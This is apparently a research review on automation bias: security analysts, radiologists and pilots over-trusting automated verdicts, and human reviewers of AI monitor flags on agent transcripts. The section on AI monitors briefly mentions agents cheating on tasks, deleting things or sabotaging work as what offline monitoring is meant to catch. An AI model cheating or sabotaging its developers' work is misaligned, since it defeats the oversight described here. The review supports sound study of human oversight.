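# Automation bias in security alert review, and whether fluent AI-written justifications make reviewers over-trust AI monitoring flags

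## Alert review, AI monitors and how over-reliance is measured

Automation bias means relying on an automated verdict instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. The term grew out of research on aviation, but the problem now also matters in computer security, where analysts increasingly review alerts that a language model has already investigated. The model gives them a verdict and a justification in ordinary prose. People who oversee AI systems do a similar job when they read warnings that one AI model has written about the conduct of another.

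In reviewing both security alerts and AI monitoring flags, the human's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Reviewers may accept too many of them, and a written rationale may lead them to accept more. A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong verdict about as easily as for a right one, so fluency is a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct. Experiments can test whether fluent justifications mislead reviewers, but only with some idea of what reviewers do and what would count as trusting a machine too much.

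### Security alerts and triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's networks and systems for attacks. Software does most of the monitoring. Intrusion detectors, monitoring programs on laptops and servers, and a central platform that gathers the logs all check recorded activity against rules. They raise an alert when activity matches a rule, which means only that the activity resembled an attack. For example, a burst of failed requests to a web server from a single address might trigger an alert.

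Security alerts usually don't correspond to a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack. Many of the others are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers, where the rule worked as intended but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. An analyst can find this out only by checking the local context.

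Triage is the first review of an alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at a university security operations center (SOC) where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The analyst checks whether the outside address in the alert has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, then matches that machine to a device and the device to a person. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small part of the time making the final judgment.

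Triage ends when the analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to more senior colleagues for investigation. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but closing a real one is a more serious mistake. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, in which case the attack continues.

### How a language model investigates an alert

The dull middle part of triage is an obvious task for a language model, and Banstola and colleagues built a system that does it. The analyst gives the model a ticket number. The model reads the ticket, identifies what information is missing and calls a tool to fetch it, such as a log search or a reputation lookup. It uses each result to choose the next lookup until it has enough for a write-up. The tools can only read data, so a botched investigation changes nothing in the SOC's systems. The model then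 drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, a recommendation and the supporting evidence, and the analyst decides what to do with the ticket.

A verdict of this kind either flags an item as a problem or clears it as harmless. Flags and clearances both come with a rationale, and both can be wrong.

How often AI agents are wrong depends heavily on how engineers set them up. Tsegai and colleagues ran agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. The agents had to escalate or dismiss each alert and justify the decision. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is now well behind the best. Of five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, even the most successful dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Wrong dismissals fell to 3.1% in a version the team built on the same model, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and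 a separate judge decides between them. All the alerts came from a single recorded attack scenario, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but wrong dismissals are clearly not flukes.

One of these agent designs dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty search shows only that the query matched nothing, but "no related activity found" looks like the result of a careful investigation. The statement may even be true, so a reviewer has to ask whether the agent searched in the right place to catch the mistake.

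### AI monitors

AI companies have a version of the same problem with their own AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent may cheat on a task or delete something it should not have. Developers also fear that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what they intended, could sabotage their work. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's messages and actions, often with its written reasoning, and there are far too many transcripts for people to read.

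Companies have a second model read the transcripts of their internal AI agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which an AI monitor flags suspicious activity in the transcripts, and a human reviewer judges whether that activity is really concerning and decides how to respond. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted.

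Simpler software won't do the job well. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other organisations, reports a search for transcripts in which an agent had refused to do its task. Searching for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. A language model can search for the meaning instead. The guide describes these scanners as a way to surface cases for "triage" and "review", terms that SOCs also use, and says they work best alongside human oversight and validation.

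The flag looks much like a short triage report. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the documentation for an open-source tool, gives the standard prompt. It contains the transcript with numbered messages, a question such as whether the assistant refused the user's request, and an instruction to explain the assessment with references to particular messages, then answer yes or no on the last line. In the documentation's example, the model writes that the assistant "clearly refused" in the second message, calls the refusal appropriate, and answers yes. The reviewer sees the explanation with clickable message numbers, so checking a citation takes a second or two, far less time than checking whether the monitor missed something elsewhere in a long transcript.

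Other software may process a flag before it reaches a person. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a second stage filters out common sources of false positives, removing 95% of the initial flags from one monitor. A summarising tool then picks out the most concerning actions, and researchers manually review about 50 transcripts a week. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, as a safeguard, staff tested their monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much cheating it misses, and that they combine the monitor with manual review.

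Oversight flags differ from security alerts in several ways, but the reviewer's basic task in both cases is to uphold or dismiss a verdict that already comes with written reasons.

### Four cases, and two names for errors

A reviewer who opens an automated verdict is in one of four situations, without knowing which.

| Verdict | What is really there | If the reviewer accepts it | If the reviewer rejects it |
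|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | A problem | The problem gets attention | A real problem goes unaddressed |
| Wrong flag | Nothing harmful | Commission error | The reviewer catches the false alarm |
| Correct clearance | Nothing harmful | The item closes, rightly | Someone investigates for nothing |
| Wrong clearance | A problem | The problem slips through | The reviewer catches the miss |

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes the definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that gives the errors their usual names. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A clear case is when a warning light fails to come on, so the person never looks. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated verdict despite available evidence against it, and upholding a wrong flag is a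 clear case.

A wrong clearance from a language model has features of both omission and commission errors. It resembles an omission error because the aid failed to report a problem, and a commission error because the reviewer followed the aid's explicit statement that the item was harmless. Different authors classify this case differently, so anyone comparing omission rates between studies should first check whether the aid merely failed to raise an alarm or explicitly declared the item harmless.

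This distinction matters because people may defer most to explicit clearances. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system's guidance is that a case is normal. The same could plausibly happen in a SOC, where nearly all alerts are harmless and analysts therefore expect a clearance.

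Reviewers can also err by trusting a monitor too little. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the practice tasks on which its models learn), but human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives. The environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the monitor would have made this failure worse.

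### Why agreement does not show over-reliance

The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI is the easiest thing to measure, but it is very weak evidence of reliance. If an analyst and an AI judge the same alerts without seeing each other's answers, and each is right 90% of the time with independent errors, they will both be right on 81% of the alerts and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore agree on 82% of the alerts without either relying on the other.

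A better measure covers only the AI's wrong verdicts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the common definitions, in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Counting every accepted error still overstates over-reliance, because some alerts are hard and the features that fooled the AI would have fooled the analyst too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that without measuring how people perform before they see the AI's output, nobody can separate reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. A stricter definition of over-reliance is therefore accepting wrong automated verdicts more often than one would reach the same wrong answer unaided.

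One way to measure over-reliance is to have each person answer twice, once before seeing the AI's verdict and once after. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches to it. If the person's first answer matched the advice, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise assumes that researchers know what the person predicted before seeing the AI's recommendation.

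The two-answer design also yields finer measures, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) surveys. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who first rates an alert's risk at 40, sees the AI's rating of 70 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

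Working analysts rarely make a judgment both before and after seeing the AI's report, because the report is already in the ticket when they open it. Asking for a first judgment changes the task, since a person who has committed to an answer may read the report differently. The alternative is a control group of other reviewers who judge the same items without AI. Suppose an AI flags 100 harmless emails, and reviewers who see the flags uphold 60 of them. If the control group wrongly reports 35 of the same emails, then 35 of the 60 mistakes would have happened anyway, and the flags account for the other 25.

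*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compares people who wrote prescriptions with and without software meant to alert them to prescribing errors. When the software wrongly raised no alert, its users missed 28.7% more errors than the control group, which had no such software. Without a control group, a count of missed errors would have included those people would have missed anyway. When the alerts were correct, they reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%.

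Field data usually lack a control group of this kind. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's reasoning had influenced their analysts, who therefore could not independently judge its accuracy.

Comparing AI-assisted reviewers with a control group without AI measures the combined effect of the verdict and rationale. To measure what the rationale adds, an experiment also needs a condition in which reviewers see only the AI's verdict. If reviewers accept wrong verdicts equally often with and without the rationale, the rationale is not causing the over-reliance.

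### Telling right from wrong, and saying yes

Suppose the rationale does raise acceptance of wrong verdicts. It might have made reviewers worse at spotting bad verdicts, or it might have made them readier to accept any verdict at all. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell two kinds of thing apart, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of correct verdicts that a reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", and the criterion, c, are:

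d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1.

In the model behind the formulas, each verdict seems more or less sound to the reviewer, who accepts any that seem sound enough to pass a certain threshold. Correct verdicts seem sounder on average than wrong ones, though the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages is d'. When d' is zero, the reviewer accepts wrong verdicts as readily as correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the reviewer accepts verdicts readily.

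An invented example shows how a rationale can make reviewers accept more verdicts without making them better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. With a bare verdict, reviewers accept 90% of correct verdicts (z = 1.282) and 60% of wrong ones (z = 0.253). With a rationale added, they accept 95% (z = 1.645) and 75% (z = 0.674).

| | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (H) | 90% | 95% |
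| Wrong verdicts accepted (F) | 60% | 75% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.77 | −1.16 |

The rationale has made these reviewers more likely to accept the AI's verdicts, whether correct or wrong, by lowering their threshold for acceptance. It has not made them better at telling the two apart. Looking only at the correct verdicts would suggest that explanations help people use good advice, while looking only at the wrong ones would suggest that explanations make people miss errors.

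Whether reviewers' overall accuracy rises or falls then depends on how often the AI is right. The rationale raises their accuracy by 5 points on correct verdicts and lowers it by 15 on wrong ones, so the effects cancel when the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, reviewers' accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, even though the share of the AI's errors they catch falls from 40% to 25%. Accepting every verdict unread would score 90%. An organisation that tracks only overall accuracy could therefore miss that its reviewers are catching fewer of the AI's errors.

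A negative criterion (c), which indicates a bias toward accepting the machine's verdicts, is not a fault in itself. Accepting most of a reliable machine's verdicts is sensible until the harm from missed errors outweighs the effort of checking. That point differs between flags and clearances, because a wrongly closed alert may hide an attack, so it makes sense to calculate d' and c separately for each. Neither measure replaces an unaided control group, whose reviewers have no machine verdict to accept.

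F is hard to estimate in practice because a good AI is seldom wrong, so reviewers see few wrong verdicts. If each arm of an experiment yields only 20 independent judgments of wrong verdicts, the 15-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 15 points, which makes it indistinguishable from chance. Researchers can plant extra errors, but participants are then reviewing an AI that is wrong more often than the one they would use at work.

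## Cockpit and mammogram experiments on deference to automated aids

Psychologists studying aviation were measuring automation bias in the 1990s. The automated aids they tested gave short instructions without reasons, so the experiments show how far people defer to unexplained advice.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka appears to describe the same experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. Each flight lasted a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding job was to keep a moving circle on target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight flights included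 100 of these events in total.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so the right response to any disagreement was to follow the instruments.

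On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, or about 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3%. Any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event, so the gap is a difference in noticing and has nothing to do with choosing the wrong button. (Skitka's discussion says the aided students responded to 65% of these events, but an average of 2.44 misses works out at 59%.)

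Students did even worse with the wrong instructions, following 3.92 of the six on average, or 65%, although the gauge or map that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

On average, these students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. All of them correctly recalled that the instruments were accurate. People can evidently know that a machine is fallible, and even overestimate how often it fails, and still act on its mistakes. Asking security analysts whether they trust their AI tools is therefore a poor way to find out whether they over-rely on them.

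The aid still improved performance overall, and Skitka's averages make it possible to work out where the gains and losses came from.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
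| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total. It makes sense, because students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow.)

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on events where it worked (a gain of 13 percentage points) and about 6 fewer on events where it failed (a loss of 52 points). If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped raising their total score once it failed on about a fifth of events, though they might well have become warier of an aid that unreliable. At the error rate in the experiment, their total score was higher with the aid, but that total doesn't show the steep drop in how many of the aid's failures they caught.

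### Professional pilots and second crew members

Undergraduates earning course credit have little reason to care how they perform in a flight simulation, so Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) ran simulated flights with pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the traditional dials. The scenarios allowed both omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

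However, pilots who reported a personal sense of accountability for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, so it is weak evidence that feeling accountable makes people careful. Pilots who are already careful may be more likely to feel accountable.

Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had never been there. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to report the signs they would have expected if the automation had been right. Investigators who ask an analyst why an alert was closed could face the same problem, because an honest account may include evidence the analyst never saw.

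The other evidence on accountability is mixed. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In their own experiment, participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not check the applicants' data more thoroughly. Those who had read about possible system errors did, and more checking went with better choices. Perhaps a sentence about responsibility is too weak to change people's behavior, whereas information about errors gives them something to look for.

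In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person guards against automation bias. Skitka's NASA report describes the study in more detail. They had 48 students fly alone and another 96 fly in pairs, with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls and the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through multiplication problems.

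The pairs did no better than the students flying alone. Across all conditions, Skitka reports an average of 1.85 misses out of six, or 31%. Two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The multiplication problems were probably part of the reason the pairs fell far short of that benefit, but both people also watched the same display and used the same aid, so their mistakes had a common cause. A second reviewer who sees the same AI verdict may not add much protection either.

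The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Ordinary training told students that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, a second kind told them that they must, and a third taught them that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors. Students taught about these errors did best, but still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but it made no difference.

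Nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors. These may be harder to prevent because a wrong instruction gives a person a cue to check something, while a silent aid gives none. The only protection is to watch all the instruments all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

### Why people follow an aid they know can be wrong

The most obvious explanation is that checking takes effort, which people can save by accepting the answer of an aid that is usually right. Kupfer and colleagues describe this using a theory of persuasion in which people either examine information carefully or rely on quick cues, such as an automated recommendation. People are more likely to rely on cues when they lack time or motivation.

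The flight experiment offers only partial support for this. Students with the aid paid less attention to the events it missed, but they found the task just as difficult as the other students did and reported trying just as hard. They also did not do significantly better at the joystick task. If the aid saved them effort, they did not notice it or put that effort into flying the aircraft.

People may also treat the machine as an authority and give its answer more weight than their own judgment. This is harder to reconcile with students who underestimated the aid's reliability and knew that the gauges were perfect. Machines also may not have any special authority. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on physicians' reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their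 accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. Deference to AI may be mostly an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure.

A third possibility is that people share responsibility with the aid as they would with a colleague. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for people's tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In the flight simulator, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). These results fit the theory well, but the students answered the questions after the flights, and those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they had done.

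Trust in the aid's accuracy also played some part. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's text has the opposite interpretation, but the negative sign in the table supports this reading. The direction of cause is again unclear, because only students who noticed the wrong instructions could count them.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Human-factors researchers had studied the two more or less separately. Complacency meant monitoring an automated system too little, and so failing to notice when it broke down. It appeared mostly when people had several tasks at once and attended to the others instead of the automated one. Automation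 bias meant using an aid's output as a shortcut when making decisions.

In their model, a person starts the task with some tendency towards complacency, which depends on the person, the workload and how reliable the system seems. That tendency draws attention away from the raw information. Usually the system is right, so nothing bad happens, and the experience of not needing to check strengthens the tendency. The lost attention causes an omission or commission error only when the system fails. Noticing a failure makes people more vigilant, at least for a while.

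This helps to explain why the flight students could be sceptical of the aid in a questionnaire and still follow it. A general belief that the aid sometimes fails does not make anyone check a particular gauge at a particular moment. It also explains why rare failures can be harder to catch when an aid is more reliable. The review concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that practice or instructions are not enough to prevent them. This conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic about commission errors, because students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions.

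A reviewer's attention may fail in two ways: they may never open the contradicting evidence, or they may look at it without taking it in. A reviewer may also understand the evidence but discount it because the machine disagrees, which is more a failure of judgment. A log of which records a reviewer opened would reveal only the failure to open the evidence.

### Radiologists and wrong mammogram suggestions

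Reading a mammogram with AI assistance is closer to alert triage than flying a simulated aircraft is. A trained professional looks at one item at a time, sees a machine's verdict on it and has to commit to an answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next.

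For the first ten mammograms, the system always suggested the correct category, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
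|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These large differences arose without any written argument. The system displayed a suggested category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that the radiologists could turn off. The radiologists also had no joystick to control or gauges to watch. Competing tasks may make deference worse, but people evidently defer to a machine even without them.

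However, the study has no readings without AI, so the differences do not measure over-reliance in the strict sense. Suppose, hypothetically, that very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of these mammograms correctly on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and right suggestions would have raised it by 17, so the harm would be much smaller than the 37-point difference.

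Sánchez raises other objections. The researchers chose the "AI" suggestions themselves rather than using a real product. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, far more often than those of systems in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

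The high error rate certainly exaggerates how many errors radiologists encounter, but not necessarily how often they accept a given error. Radiologists who often see a system fail have more chances to become suspicious of it, so they might be even more likely to accept a wrong suggestion from a system that almost never fails. The low stakes, however, could exaggerate how often they accept errors, because people may check less when nobody can get hurt.

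The simulation's effect is also hard to judge. A real system would probably make most of its mistakes on difficult images, where radiologists would have more trouble catching them but would also make more mistakes of their own.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, address two of these problems by using a commercial AI system and also testing readers without it. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI, which marked regions it rated as suspicious. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

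Readers missed 29% of those cancers on their own, and the missing marks appear to account for a further 32 percentage points. The sample was small, and every reader saw the cases without AI first, so some other change between the two rounds could have contributed. The researchers also deliberately chose cases the AI got wrong, including 14 false alarms, so it was wrong on almost half the test set. Even so, this is better evidence of over-reliance than the much larger differences in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

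Even so, radiologists do not necessarily do worse with AI overall. Sánchez also describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. If relying on the AI had made radiologists miss many more cancers, we would expect more to be diagnosed between screening rounds. That rate was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

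### What experience protects against

Experience helped the radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. When suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced group. But even the very experienced radiologists got over half of those mammograms wrong. That group had only five members, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

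The advantage of experience is clearest when the machine flags a problem that isn't there. Dratsch and colleagues measured how far the radiologists followed suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was. The average bias score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar result. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 23.3% with them. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, but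 the pattern is consistent with expertise letting readers recognise that a marked feature is harmless.

Experience seems to protect people much less when an automated aid misses something. The readers studied by Taib and colleagues were highly experienced, but they caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. In an editorial about the study, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser noted that experienced readers used good judgment when the AI raised false alarms but tended to be misled by its misses.

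The eye-tracking data suggest why. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. This is the withdrawal of attention that Parasuraman and Manzey described. An expert's skill at recognising cancer is of little use on a part of the image that the expert barely looks at. A false alarm instead draws the expert's attention to the place where the AI made its mistake.

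If the same holds in a SOC, senior analysts should be fairly good at rejecting wrong flags but much worse at catching wrong clearances, which are more dangerous. The comparison is inexact because an unmarked region of a mammogram only implies that the region is clear, whereas a language model explicitly labels an alert harmless and lists what it checked. The list might help the analyst notice a gap in the investigation, or it might make the investigation look complete.

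Knowing about AI does not make professionals immune either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately. Because all 44 had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

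## How alert volume and false alarms change what analysts trust

The aids in the cockpit and mammogram experiments were right most of the time. By contrast, most security alerts turn out to be harmless, so analysts learn that an alarm probably means nothing. This experience mainly protects them from one form of automation bias, believing false alarms. It does little to stop them from trusting a system that raises no alarm.

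### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Human-factors researchers divide people's responses to an alarm system into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as accepting the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. This is narrower than the "reliance" in "over-reliance", which covers any use of a machine's verdict. Researchers can observe both behaviours without having to infer how much trust lies behind them.

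Suppose a detector checks a million log records, 100 of which belong to attacks. It flags 99 of those 100, but also 1% of the harmless records. That produces 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are right. Of the 989,902 records it doesn't flag, only one belongs to an attack. An analyst who learns from experience will doubt this detector's alarms but trust that the records it doesn't flag are harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how security teams edit their detection rules, credits Stefan Axelsson with the underlying argument that when attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

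*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. The resulting false alarms reduce operators' trust, so operators respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. But a low threshold also means fewer misses, which gives operators more reason to relax when no alarm sounds.

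False alarms are also much easier to notice than missed attacks. An analyst who checks a false alarm usually learns within minutes that it was false. A missed attack may surface months later or never, so a detector can seem to miss fewer attacks than it does.

The evidence on false alarms is somewhat inconsistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. It also cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. False alarms can therefore reduce reliance as well as compliance, at least when people have another way to watch for danger, such as looking at the road. Security analysts lack a comparable alternative because they can't read a million log records themselves.

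### An experiment with 50% and 86% false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect people who triage security alerts. The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office. They analysed the results of 51. Each person played a junior analyst and had to escalate or dismiss each of 50 simulated alarms.

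Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", where someone appears to log in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. An alarm might show logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Participants saw the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user was on a virtual private network, which can make a login appear to come from somewhere else. They also had a "playbook" with typical travel times and advice on judging the alarms.

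The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group in which 50% of the alarms were false or one in which 86% were. The participants did not know which group they were in, how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median sensitivity (share of true alarms escalated) | 83% | 86% |
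| Median precision (share of escalations that were true alarms) | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Median share of decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |

Precision was 47 percentage points lower in the 86% group (given in the paper as 47%), a relative fall of 59%. The difference in precision and the 40% increase in time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not.

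The larger share of false alarms could explain nearly all of the fall in precision, even if it did not impair people's judgment. The reported averages imply that people in both groups escalated roughly a quarter of the false alarms they saw. Suppose a person escalates 25% of false alarms and 78% of true ones, which was the average in the 50% group. This person's precision would be 76% with 25 alarms of each kind, but 34% with 7 true alarms and 43 false ones.

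The researchers suggest that the 50% group may have become better at recognising which alarms to dismiss, or that the 86% group escalated doubtful alarms to be safe. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many more alarms than seemed necessary, so as not to miss a threat. Both explanations are possible, but the precision figures can be explained without either. Whatever the cause, the escalations would burden senior colleagues, who would receive about two false alarms for every true one.

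The sensitivity result is also weaker than it looks. The medians were close, but average sensitivity was 78% in the 50% group and 69% in the 86% group. People in the 86% group saw only seven true alarms each, so each miss lowered a person's score by 14 percentage points. With such coarse scores and about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real decline.

People may have taken longer because they check more carefully when they distrust a detector, or because they need to see more real attacks before they can recognise one quickly. False alarms might also take longer to judge, but the researchers did not compare decision times for true and false alarms. The 86% group did not report a heavier workload or more frustration, and both groups' average confidence in their decisions was 3.84 out of 5.

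The experiment provides little evidence about fatigue, because it lasted under an hour, or about reliance, because participants judged only events that had set off an alarm. Working analysts would also know their own network, and in an earlier experiment cited in the paper, such knowledge affected accuracy more than general expertise did.

A 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which the paper also describes, gives better evidence that seeing few attacks harms judgment. Participants trained on alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then all were tested on a set in which 32% were real. Those who trained with more threats caught more of the real ones in the test and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones. Because the proportion of threats in the test was the same for both groups, its effect on precision can't explain the difference.

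### Why people miss rare attacks

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Someone who almost never finds a target tends to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Demanding stronger evidence is partly sensible, since a faint sign of an attack is more likely to be innocent when attacks are rare, but it also leads analysts to miss more of the attacks that do occur.

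In a 2018 experiment on phishing, Sawyer and Hancock found that people detected a smaller share of malicious emails as those emails became rarer. According to the intrusion-alarm paper, this effect appeared only when 1% of the emails were malicious. That could explain why sensitivity did not fall in the 86% group, where one alarm in seven was real.

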